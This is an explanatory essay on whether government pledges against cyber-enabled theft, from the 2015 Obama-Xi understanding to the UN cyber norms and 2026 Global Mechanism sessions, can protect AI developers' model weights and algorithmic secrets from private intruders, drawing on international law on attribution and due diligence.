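# Whether government pledges against cyber theft can protect AI developers' secrets from private intruders

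## What governments have promised, and who steals secrets

Since 2015 several governments have promised one another not to steal business secrets by breaking into computers. The best known is the promise President Barack Obama of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. Such a promise covers only what governments do and places no direct duty on companies or individuals, so a government can keep it while a company in its territory continues to steal. A promise with that limit is a state-only pledge. A non-theft pledge is a state-only pledge not to steal a defined class of secrets or knowingly support their theft.

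Both presidents knew that they could not control every private hacker. At their joint news conference, Obama said Xi had told him he "can't guarantee the behavior of every single person on Chinese soil", according to the White House's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Obama answered that he could not vouch for every American either. He said his government would not sponsor cyber theft, and that when it learned that private parties were stealing, it would take the matter seriously and help enforce the law. He hoped for the same from Xi.

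A private intruder is anyone outside government who breaks into a system to take secrets. Commercial rivals and criminals want AI developers' secrets as much as states do, and it is not clear that a promise between two presidents gives developers any protection from private intruders.

### The 2015 pledge

The pledge is a sentence in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit. In it, the United States and China agree that their governments will not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", a term that here covers trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same sentence a day later in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States*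 (2015).

Almost every term in that sentence narrows it. The promise binds only governments. "Knowingly" excuses a government that supports a thief unwittingly. "Cyber-enabled" arguably leaves out an employee who carries a drive out of the building, and the phrase about intent leaves out spying for military or diplomatic purposes.

A second document from the same visit, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, is broader. Its version of the promise doesn't mention computers, so it covers the misappropriation of secrets by any means. It also mentions companies, with both countries affirming that "states and companies should not by illegal methods make use of technology" for commercial gain. But "should not" is weaker than the wording of the cyber sentence, in which the governments agreed on what neither of them "will" do. The governments also attached no procedure to the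 economic document for dealing with a company that does it anyway.

The practical commitments that accompany the cyber sentence are more relevant to private intruders. Each government agreed to respond in good time when the other asks for information or help with malicious online activity. Each also agreed to cooperate, as far as its own laws and international obligations allow, with the other's requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and curb attacks coming from its own territory, and to report back on the results where appropriate. They created a high-level dialogue to supervise these commitments, which was to meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would chair it for the United States. China would send an official of ministerial rank and representatives of its police, state security,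 justice and internet authorities. The participants would review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests, and would use a hotline for cases that needed escalation.

In *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, the two American chairs, Lynch and Johnson, described the dialogue as a way to make sure both countries upheld their commitments. It was a modest one, because none of these clauses requires a government to look for thieves on its own initiative. They require it only to respond and cooperate once a request arrives, and a request can arrive only after the victim has noticed the intrusion and traced it to a country.

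The 2015 pledge was political and not legally binding. The two governments issued parallel statements, as the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* put it, and by the middle of October they had released no more detailed documents, according to Conventus Law (2015). They signed no treaty on the subject, named no court or arbitrator to rule on a breach and agreed on no penalty. Obama called the result "a common understanding" and said that Washington would watch whether actions followed the words. (Whether they did is still in dispute.)

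The pledge left in place an executive order of April 2015 that also applies to private persons. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) describe the order in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. It allows the Treasury to freeze the property of any person or entity responsible for certain serious cyber intrusions, including large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The law firm Akin Gump similarly wrote in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* that the United States might still act against Chinese companies that had already profited from stolen data.

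### How the wording spread

Several American allies tried to reproduce the understanding between Obama and Xi in their own dealings with China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Britain was the first, within weeks. In October 2015, it and China agreed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015) not to "conduct or support" cyber theft of the same kinds of secret. The statement was no more binding than the Obama-Xi understanding. The Register's *UK/China cyber security deal* (2015) reported that Xi and Prime Minister David Cameron had signed no formal agreement on the subject, and that British spokespeople did not want to call the joint statement legally binding. The two countries repeated the promise in June 2016, in the UK government's *China-UK High Level Security Dialogue* (2016), and also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests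 for help.

The United States agreed on nearly identical language with South Korea, reproduced in TaoSecurity's *South Korea Signs Up to Cyber Theft Pledge* (2015). At Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015, the leaders of the G20 (2015), which includes China, Russia and the United States, affirmed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. (ICT is information and communications technology.) G20 communiqués state policy and create no legal obligation. Australia reached its own deal with China in April 2017, recorded in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *High-Level Security Dialogue with China* (2017), and Canada followed that June, as the Prime Minister of Canada (2017) announced. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) lists Germany among the countries with a similar declaration.

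These texts are close copies, but the British, Australian and G20 versions omit the word "knowingly", which the Canadian and South Korean versions keep. Read strictly, the shorter wording would cover a government that subsidises a company without realising that the company steals. No tribunal interprets any of these documents, so the difference matters mainly for what one government can plausibly accuse another of doing. In every version, a country or its government makes the promise.

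Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, a US State Department-funded study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, derive three expectations from the G20 text. Governments should be able to give assurances that they do not steal for their own economies. They should also give owners of secrets adequate legal protection and bring their industries' cybersecurity up to a suitable level. Only the assurance about stealing follows from the G20 sentence. The other two would help against private intruders, but the G20 leaders did not promise them in that sentence.

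### Trade secrets and AI secrets

A trade secret is business information, such as a chemical formula or a customer list, that has commercial value because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. A patent holder receives a temporary monopoly in return for publishing an invention, but the owner of a trade secret has no monopoly, so a rival who works out the same information by honest means may use it. Protection ends once the information becomes public.

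Priyandita and Hogeveen observe that China, in trying to meet World Trade Organization standards, has focused on types of intellectual property such as copyrights and trademarks, while American officials have worried increasingly about trade secrets and other sensitive business information.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are one of the two most valuable kinds of secret an AI developer has. Producing them can take months of work and a great deal of computing power, but anyone who copies the finished files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying for the training. They can also retrain it to remove safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

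Algorithmic secrets are the know-how for making models, including network design, data preparation, and the training settings that lower costs or improve results. Some of this fits into a few pages of notes or an engineer's memory. A thief still needs chips and data to build a model with it, but can reuse it in later models, whereas stolen weights lose value as newer models surpass them.

Neither sort can be recovered the way a stolen painting can. When police return a painting, the thief no longer has it. When an intruder copies a company's files, the company still has the originals and may not notice for months. By then the intruder may have stored more copies in several countries. Handing over one drive does not prove that no other copy exists, and an engineer cannot unlearn a method. Punishment may discourage the next thief, but it does not make the information secret again. A pledge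 is therefore worth most to an AI developer if it prevents the first copy.

### Espionage for companies and espionage for security

The 2015 pledge rests on a distinction that American officials had pressed for years. They held that governments will keep spying on one another for national security but should not commit economic espionage, which is stealing business secrets to give to their own companies. Obama said at the news conference that his government did not engage in economic espionage, and American intelligence agencies had said before the summit that they collected nothing to give US companies a commercial benefit.

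US criminal law defines "economic espionage" differently. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, as Priyandita and Hogeveen explain, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage when the thief means to benefit a foreign power. The law has a separate offence, theft of trade secrets, for secrets related to a product in interstate or foreign commerce. An engineer who copies a rival's design purely to start a business would commit theft of trade secrets, not economic espionage. From here on, "economic espionage" has its diplomatic meaning.

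Chinese law has no equivalent concept. Chinese authorities deal with such conduct under the unfair-competition law, the trade-secret provisions of the criminal code and the cybersecurity law, while the crime of espionage covers work for intelligence organisations. China says it opposes all cyberattacks and the militarisation of cyberspace, and it calls accusations of state hacking baseless attempts to discredit it. At the news conference Xi said China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets", invited the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels and warned against politicising the issue. In a speech in Seattle three days earlier, he had gone further than the text of the pledge, saying his government would not engage in commercial theft or "encourage or support such attempts by anyone".

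Rollins and colleagues thought the pledge appeared to signal China's first acceptance of the American distinction between hacking for security and hacking for commercial gain. That may be too generous. The Carnegie Endowment points out that neither president explained where he saw the line. The omission matters a good deal for AI, because a single theft of a general-purpose model's weights can serve both an army and a software company.

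### Five kinds of intruder

Thieves of business secrets differ in who decides on the theft and what they do with the secrets. Five kinds cover most cases.

| Intruder | Who decides on the theft | What happens to the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government unit | Military or intelligence officers | The state keeps it or passes it to companies |
| Contractor under orders | Officials who hire a private firm or freelancer for the job | The contractor delivers it to those officials |
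| Speculative contractor | The hacking firm or freelancer | The contractor looks for a government buyer |
| Company stealing for its own use | The company's managers or staff | The company uses it in its own products or research |
| Criminal group | The group's members | The group sells it, or demands money from the victim |

In 2015, American officials had government units most clearly in mind. In May 2014 the US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military hackers for computer hacking and economic espionage against six American entities in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. Rollins and colleagues recount that Attorney General Eric Holder called these the first charges brought against a state actor for that type of hacking.

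The categories of private intruder can overlap, and the same firm may be a contractor under orders at one time and a speculative contractor at another. The difference is whether officials commissioned the theft beforehand or only bought what was stolen. A company that steals because officials told it to is a contractor under orders, even if it also profits. Outsiders may find it hard to establish whether officials ordered a theft, particularly in China, where the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges businesses to cooperate with intelligence work, according to Priyandita and Hogeveen. A criminal group may also sell to a government, but it will sell to anyone who pays, and it can make money without a buyer by threatening the victim with publication.

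Any of the five intruders may use an insider, meaning an employee or supplier with legitimate access, to get at a secret. An intelligence service can recruit an engineer, a competitor can do the same with a job offer, and a criminal group can buy a password. An insider therefore belongs in the same category as the intruder he or she is working for.

People disagree about what a pledge between governments can do about private intruders. One view is that such pledges cover only what states themselves do, and should not be expected to do more. Another is that a government can accept a duty to restrain intruders on its territory and be held to it. A third is that governments should rely instead on criminal and trade law, which can be used against both the thief and the company that uses the stolen secrets. There are also arguments for and against a proposed new pledge that would cover only AI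 secrets.

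## The view that such pledges stop at the state

The day after Obama and Xi announced the 2015 pledge, Wiseman and Dilanian (2015), in *US-China agreement on cybertheft a first step*, asked whether spying by private Chinese companies would replace spying by the state. On one view, nothing in the pledge prevents that. The argument rests mainly on the pledge's wording, because anyone who accuses a government of a breach has to show that the theft fits every element of it, and each element excludes some thefts.

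### The 2015 wording, element by element

To show that a government "conducted" a theft, an accuser has to connect the intrusion to people who work for that government, which is difficult when officials hire people outside it. Betsy Page Sigman, a cybersecurity specialist at Georgetown University, told Wiseman and Dilanian that the Chinese government could "use intermediaries" and that outsiders might struggle to find out. The two governments also left "government" undefined, so it is unclear whether the text covers theft by the staff of a state-owned manufacturer that competes for customers like any other company. The word "conduct" plainly doesn't cover what private people do on their own account.

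The word "support" extends the promise to thefts that other people carry out. Paying a hacker before the job or lending the tools for it would qualify on any reading. It is less clear that toleration would, since a police force that knows about a gang and leaves it alone does not support the gang in the ordinary sense of the word. The White House fact sheet also has a separate clause on malicious activity "emanating from their territory", in which the governments promise only to cooperate with requests to curb it. They would hardly have needed that clause if "support" already included doing nothing. An accuser could still argue that a government shelters thieves, and so supports them, when it receives good evidence against them and blocks every investigation. But that argument requires a record of refused requests, so it cannot be made about a gang that nobody has identified.

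Because of the word "knowingly", an accuser needs evidence of what officials knew. An official who suspects that a subsidised company steals can avoid asking, and the governments did not specify whether such wilful ignorance counts as knowledge. If only actual knowledge counts, the accuser probably needs intercepted messages, leaked files or a defector. A government that has such evidence may not want to publish it, because that could expose the source.

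A theft is "cyber-enabled" if it is carried out using computers, which covers a break-in over the internet but arguably not carrying a drive out of the building. A lawyer could argue either way about an engineer who logs in with a valid password and uploads files to a private account, because the engineer has used a network to steal but has not broken into anything. If an employee sells a password to a hacker, the theft is cyber-enabled even though an insider made it possible.

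The last element is the intent to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. This requirement excludes military and diplomatic spying. It also excludes much ordinary crime, since an extortionist may not care whether a competitor benefits.

The sentence is also unclear about whose intent matters. Suppose that an intelligence agency pays a hacking firm for military secrets, and the firm also sells commercial secrets to manufacturers. If the government's intent is what matters, the agency has kept the pledge, even though its money keeps the firm in business. But if the thief's intent matters, the agency is in breach once it knows about the commercial sales. In the White House transcript of the news conference, Xi's summary of the pledge omitted the intent phrase. He said neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", which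 would rule out theft for any purpose. However, both governments published the longer version and cite that one.

### Mattis's questions

Peter Mattis, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, thought the pledge's wording was straightforward in both English and Chinese. His doubts in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation* (Mattis, 2015) were mostly about who was making the promise and what they understood by it.

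Xi had repeated Beijing's position that China does not steal intellectual property as a matter of policy. Mattis considered this a deliberate falsehood, and pointed out that a promise to stop means nothing from a government that denies ever having started. He hoped that Chinese officials had admitted more in private. A government that has never acknowledged using hackers can also easily blame any later intrusion on private criminals.

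Mattis also noticed that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was not part of the new dialogue on cybercrime. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security took part, but neither has the authority to enter PLA compounds to investigate or make arrests. Mattis considered the PLA one of the most significant Chinese perpetrators of commercial theft, so the officials answering American requests could not have acted against some of the most likely suspects. But he expected the army to obey the Communist Party, and thought that a dramatic fall in its spying would be visible within weeks if Xi meant what he had said.

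Mattis's third doubt concerned the purpose of the spying. He wrote that China's large apparatus for collecting foreign scientific and industrial information exists to promote national development, not to give Chinese companies a competitive advantage. A Chinese official could therefore accept the pledge in good faith and still believe that most of this work fell outside it. Mattis did not expect Washington to accept the distinction.

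### When a private act counts as the state's

International lawyers have worked out in more detail when to treat a person's act as the act of a state rather than as private conduct. They call this attribution, a word that in cybersecurity means finding out who carried out an intrusion. The usual starting point is *State responsibility* (2001), a set of articles with commentaries by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts.

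The rules of attribution cannot settle whether a government has broken the 2015 pledge. They establish only whether an act is the state's. A legal breach also requires a legal obligation, which the pledge did not create. The rules are still a useful guide to how broadly words such as "conduct" and "support" might apply, because governments and courts have argued about similar questions for more than a century.

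The general principle is that private conduct is not the state's. Four of the articles matter most for hackers.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including ministries, armies and local councils, whatever the official's rank and even if the activity is commercial. A government cannot avoid this responsibility by denying in its own law that a body belongs to it. Under Article 7, the state is also responsible for an officer who disobeys orders while acting in an official capacity, but not for one who steals purely as a private individual.

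Article 5 concerns bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under its law. In the Commission's example, the acts of a railway company with police powers count as the state's when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. State ownership does not decide whether a body's acts fall under the article. The duty of Chinese businesses to cooperate with intelligence work would probably not bring them all under Article 5, because a country's law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority.

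Article 8 is the main rule for contractors. It attributes a private person's act to the state if the person was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to relate to the specific operation. The commentary treats state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise public powers or the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. In one case, a state-owned oil company had seized property, but there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure, and the tribunal did not attribute it to the state.

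Article 11 covers private acts that a state later adopts as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, Iran's leaders publicly approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this turned it into an act of the Iranian state. Approval alone is not normally enough. The state must clearly and unequivocally adopt the conduct as its own, which the Commission distinguishes from "mere support or endorsement".

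Two international courts disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. The International Court of Justice set the stricter test in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the forces of the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But the court would not treat the contras' abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. It did hold, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached the rule against intervening in another state's affairs by training, arming and financing the contras.

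The court applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica, in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries. The court required proof of instructions or effective control "in respect of each operation" and did not find it. A group in "complete dependence" on a state can also count as its organ, but the Bosnian Serb forces retained too much autonomy. (The court did find that Serbia had broken a separate treaty duty to prevent genocide.)

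The looser test comes from the appeal of Duško Tadić before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. ICTY (1999) argued that the same conditions should decide both whether a state is responsible for an act and whether a conflict is international. It held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organised military group if it has "overall control" of the group. A state has such control if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions, but it need not order each operation. The jurist Antonio Cassese recounts that the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007, partly because the tribunal had proposed it to classify an armed conflict.

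This disagreement probably matters less for hackers than it first appears. According to IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest of the tribunal's case law, the looser test is for armed forces, militias and paramilitary units. For a single individual, or a group without military organisation, the Tadić judges also required either specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards. A hacking company has managers and office rules but no military organisation, so this stricter test would probably apply to it.

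### Where the pledge is wider and where it is narrower

The pledge is wider than the attribution rules in one important respect. An accuser who relies on "knowingly support" has to show only that officials knew about the theft and helped, not that they controlled anything. Similarly, in the second half of the Nicaragua judgment, the American breach lay in supporting the contras, not in what the contras did with that support. The Commission's own rule on aid and assistance, Article 16, concerns help that one state gives another, so a promise not to help private thieves covers conduct that Article 16 does not.

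In other respects the pledge is narrower than attribution. It covers only theft that involves a computer and is intended to benefit a company, while attribution requires neither. Attribution also doesn't depend on what senior officials knew, since an officer who exceeds orders still acts for the state. Under the pledge, a government could say that an officer had gone rogue and that it had neither conducted nor knowingly supported the theft.

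The pledge's requirement of knowledge may be less strict than it sounds. When the ICJ considered complicity in genocide, it treated an accomplice as acting knowingly if it "was aware or should have been aware" of the perpetrator's intent. On that reading, wilful ignorance would not be an excuse. But the court did not find Serbia complicit, because no one had conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill when the Bosnian Serb command made it. An accuser trying to prove that a ministry knew of a contractor's plans would face a similar problem, although a diplomatic accusation does not have to meet a court's standard of proof.

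An example makes the difference between the two tests clearer. Suppose an intruder breaks into an AI developer's network and copies its notes on training methods, and a rival company in the intruder's country later uses them. The table gives the result for each of the five kinds of intruder, assuming the accuser can prove all the facts.

| Intruder | Has the government broken the 2015 pledge? | Is the theft the state's act in international law? |
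|---|---|---|
| Government unit | Yes, by conducting the theft | Yes, under Article 4, even if the officers exceeded their orders |
| Contractor under orders | Yes, by conducting or knowingly supporting it | Yes, under Article 8, because officials gave the instructions |
| Speculative contractor | Probably not at the first purchase, but arguably once officials buy regularly | No, unless the state openly adopts the theft or begins to give instructions |
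| Company stealing for its own use | No, unless officials knowingly help | No, and usually not even if the state owns the company |
| Criminal group | No, unless officials knowingly help and the intent is to benefit companies | No, unless officials direct the group |

The "yes" answers for government units and contractors assume that officials wanted to help the rival company. If officials wanted the notes for a military laboratory and the rival obtained them later, the pledge would not apply, but the theft would still be the state's act. When companies or criminals act alone, the government is not responsible under either test. The governments promised nothing about receiving stolen secrets, so the rival company can use the notes without its government breaking the pledge.

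### Buying what someone else has stolen

The speculative contractor is the hard case because the government becomes involved only after the theft. In a single purchase, a freelancer steals the training notes without any encouragement and then sells them to a ministry. The theft was complete before the ministry knew about it, and it is difficult to support something that has already happened. The ministry has rewarded the thief and may use the notes, but the pledge covers only theft and support for theft.

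Article 11 does not help an accuser much either. A state can adopt conduct by its actions as well as its words, so an accuser might compare a ministry that keeps and uses stolen files with Iran's decision to prolong the embassy occupation. But Iran's leaders announced their policy publicly, while a ministry that buys secrets quietly is trying to keep its role hidden. Its purchase falls far short of a clear and unequivocal acknowledgement. For the same reason, it would not meet the Tadić judges' alternative of public approval.

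Regular buying is different because it encourages further theft. A contractor who has sold to the same ministry five times steals a sixth set of files expecting to sell those too, and the earlier payments have covered the costs of the work. If officials understand this, they are supporting the next theft in much the same way as if they had paid in advance. Regular buying also makes it harder for the state to plead ignorance. In its commentary on officials who exceed their powers, the Commission observes that when misconduct is "systematic or recurrent" the state knew or ought to have known of it. The passage is about officials, not private hackers, but the same inference applies to a ministry that buys stolen data every few months, which can hardly claim not to know where the data comes from.

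A pattern of purchases therefore arguably breaks the pledge, but it would not by itself make the thefts the state's own acts. The ICJ did not find American funding enough to make the contras' acts those of the United States, and the contras depended on that money much more heavily than a hacking firm with several customers depends on one ministry. The answer changes if the ministry asks for a particular company's files, because it has then given instructions, or something close to them, and its supplier is working under orders. A general announcement that the ministry pays well for foreign technology is somewhere in between, and neither the pledge nor the Commission's articles settles that case.

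A government can also use the intent requirement as a defence. If the ministry buys only material with military value, it can say it never meant to help a company, even though its payments sustain a firm that sells everything else to manufacturers. To rebut this, an accuser needs to know both what the ministry bought and what it knew about the firm's other customers.

### Commercial intent and national security

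The intent requirement causes problems well beyond contractors. The American legal scholars Goldsmith and Williams argue in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage* (2017) that it depends on a distinction between commercial and security purposes that the United States and China draw differently. Xi has urged officials to adopt a comprehensive idea of national security that includes the economy. China's National Security Law, adopted less than three months before the pledge, explicitly covers economic security. If economic strength is part of national security, virtually any economic goal of the Communist Party can qualify as a security goal. An official could order the theft of a turbine design for a state manufacturer and sincerely describe it as a security operation. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the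 requirement meant.

The American rule against spying to benefit private firms is not especially clear either. Rascoff (2016), in *The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, traces it back to at least the 1970s, when it was an internal policy of the intelligence agencies. Stansfield Turner, President Carter's director of central intelligence, considered abandoning it and asked, if the economy is not a national security matter, "then what is!?" He dropped the idea when his senior staff objected. In 2014 President Obama put the rule into a presidential directive, which forbids collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote exempts certain economic purposes, such as identifying sanctions violations or foreign government influence.

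Rascoff concludes that the rule appears to allow intelligence sharing that enriches particular companies if officials frame the purpose as national security. American officials have maintained that they may not spy on Airbus to benefit Boeing but may spy on foreign trade negotiators to help American industries. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the second practice is acceptable. The American answer has the advantage of depending largely on who receives the information, which an investigator can sometimes trace. A government's intent, on which the 2015 pledge depends, is harder to observe.

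The governments did not define the boundary, so any country can say that an attack was for national security, as Lemos (2015) pointed out within a week in *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't make the wording useless.

Vague wording can restrain a government if it gives accusers a standard to cite. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Wiseman and Dilanian that China could no longer "just shrug" after agreeing to answer American requests. At the news conference, according to the White House transcript, Obama accepted that international rules would not prevent every cybercrime, but thought that with them countries would know what was expected and could be "held accountable".

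There is some evidence that accusers do use the standard. Goldsmith and Williams observe that when American prosecutors charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec in 2017, the indictment echoed the terms of the pledge. The prosecutors stressed the commercial purpose and noted that the stolen satellite-navigation technology "had no military applications". Goldsmith and Williams took the case as a sign that the norm was weak, because China was either violating the deal or exploiting its ambiguities. Both readings can be right, since a government may break a rule and still face worse diplomatic consequences than it would have without one.

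An accuser who relies on the standard can also avoid borderline cases by choosing a clear one, such as officials stealing the design of a household appliance and passing it to a single manufacturer. That theft would be hard to fit under any definition of national security. But the accuser still needs evidence that officials were involved. If the accused government blames private criminals and nobody can prove otherwise, the 2015 documents allow the accuser only to ask for help with the investigation.

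## The view that governments can be bound to restrain private intruders

On a second view, a government accused of breaking the 2015 pledge should not be able to end the matter by replying that private criminals carried out the theft. The criminals live, rent servers and hold bank accounts in particular countries, and in each country only the local government can lawfully seize a computer or make an arrest. Even if a government doesn't command private hackers, it can usefully promise to act against those on its own territory once it learns of them.

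International lawyers call this due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harmful acts that it knows people are launching from its territory. The government is responsible for its own inaction rather than for the theft, so an accuser does not need to show that officials ordered, controlled or paid for anything. Proving what officials knew also becomes easier, because the victim's government can send them a notice that identifies the servers and the suspects. The duty would cover theft by a speculative contractor, a company stealing for its own use or a criminal group, even when they act alone.

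The duty also gives a government a reason to train police and pass laws if other states will blame it for failing to pursue thieves. It would not have that reason if it only had to keep its own agencies from stealing.

### From a minefield to the UN norms

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

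The judges also refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But because a victim cannot investigate inside another country, they let Britain prove Albania's knowledge with circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and minelayers could hardly have worked there unseen. A hacker in a rented flat is much harder to spot, so a court would probably want evidence that the state had been notified, or something equally direct. They also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when it later swept the channel without permission, so a victim whose requests for help go unanswered cannot simply go in and collect the evidence.

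Other cases apply similar reasoning to private conduct. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, decided in 1938 and 1941, concerned a privately owned smelter in Canada whose fumes had damaged farms and forests across the American border. The tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury of this kind in another. In the Tehran embassy case, the court found Iran at fault even for the period before its leaders endorsed the occupation, because they had done nothing to protect the embassy from the militants. When the court held in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, it explained that a state under such a duty must use the means reasonably available to it, but does not break the duty merely because the crime happens anyway.

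In 2015, a United Nations group of governmental experts, including experts from China, Russia and the United States, wrote the idea into a list of eleven cyber norms. The General Assembly called by consensus on all states to be guided by the list. A later group repeated and explained the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Under the central norm, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts carried out by digital means. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, traces this norm to the principle of due diligence.

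In a separate passage, the experts addressed proxies, meaning people outside government who act on its behalf. States "must not" use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts, and "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory to commit such acts. The first part adds little to the rules on contractors acting under orders. The second part might cover independent thieves, but its wording is weaker than "must not".

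Under another norm, states should respond when another state asks them to curb malicious activity coming from their territory, but only if the target is critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or a power grid. Each state decides which of its own sectors are critical, so an AI developer's government could add the developer's data centres to its list. The country receiving the request might still not accept that copying a file harmed an essential service. Under a vaguer norm on criminal use of technology, states need only "consider how best to cooperate" in exchanging information and prosecuting offenders.

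### What a government must know and do

The United Nations experts defined "knowingly" in practical terms in 2021. The expectation applies if a state is aware of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory, or if another state notifies it in good faith. The state should then take whatever steps are appropriate and "reasonably available and feasible" to find, investigate and deal with the activity. The experts did not expect any government to monitor everything on its networks.

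If an AI developer discovers that someone is copying its files through servers in another country, its government should notify that country, which should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the accusation. The notified country should also try to end the activity by proportionate and effective means, within its capacity and its own law. If it lacks the skills, it may ask other states or private companies for help. The experts added that a country is not responsible for an incident merely because the incident originated there or because the country received a notice.

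This is useful to diplomats, but it leaves the hardest questions open. The experts set no deadline for replying to a notice and no standard for the evidence in it, and nobody is responsible for judging whether a government's steps were reasonable. A government can therefore acknowledge every notice and open a file on each without arresting anyone.

AI secrets can also be stolen too quickly for the duty to stop the theft. Two terabytes of model weights take about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a notice arrives the following week, there is no longer an "ongoing activity" to end. The police may still find the intruder before he sells the files or breaks into another company, so the duty is more useful against a group that steals repeatedly than against a first theft.

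Governments also differ in their capacity to restrain intruders. At a UN session in July 2026, Kiribati's delegate explained that the three people in the room handled the country's cybersecurity, incident-response and legal work between them. Intruders anywhere can rent servers in such a country. Due diligence requires only what is feasible, so a government with so few staff is obliged to do little.

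A UN working group open to all member states took over the discussion in 2021 and finished in July 2025. In the group's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), the states repeated the territory norm and said they would welcome further discussion of it. They added no detail about what a notified government must do, and listed due diligence only among the legal topics on which they had exchanged views. According to Digital Watch, which follows internet diplomacy, some delegations had complained during the negotiations that the draft did not adequately reflect due diligence. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called the approved text "significantly watered down" in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*.

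The working group made more progress on procedures for requests between governments. In May 2024 it launched a global directory of contact points, so that a government under attack can find the responsible official abroad. The UN tests the directory every six months. The secretariat also drafted a template for messages between contacts, which states agreed to keep discussing as a voluntary tool. A template could help slightly, since a government that receives a complete request has fewer excuses for delay.

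Its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026. It takes decisions by consensus, so any state can block one. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes an unresolved split between states that want to apply the existing rules and states that want new binding ones. According to the paper, the early results will probably be practical, such as a contact directory that works in a crisis and shared understandings of how the norms apply to ransomware. States' objections also kept 50 of 92 outside organisations from taking part, including incident responders and network operators, who often see intrusions before governments do. Two smaller groups, one on threats and the other on building states' capacity, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

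The July session at least addressed the right problem. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), delegations said that the distinctions between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were becoming less clear, and that governments were using proxies so they could deny involvement.

### Whether the duty is binding

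The eleven norms are voluntary, but due diligence may still be binding, because a voluntary norm can repeat an existing legal duty. The United Nations working group agreed that the norms neither replace nor alter states' legal obligations. The dispute is about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty applies to computers. If it does, a government that ignores a valid notice breaks the law, and the victim's state may be entitled to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps taken to make that government comply. If it does not, the victim's state can protest, impose lawful sanctions or withhold cooperation.

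France, Germany and the Netherlands are among the governments that have treated due diligence as an obligation, and the African Union took a similar view in its 2024 common position. The *EU Statement* (2026), issued by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, lists due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules of international law". In the debate on 22 July, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Estonia referred to "the obligation of due diligence". South Africa said that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps". Colombia wanted the obligation to apply equally to all states, whatever their level of technology, and called for guidelines on compliance.

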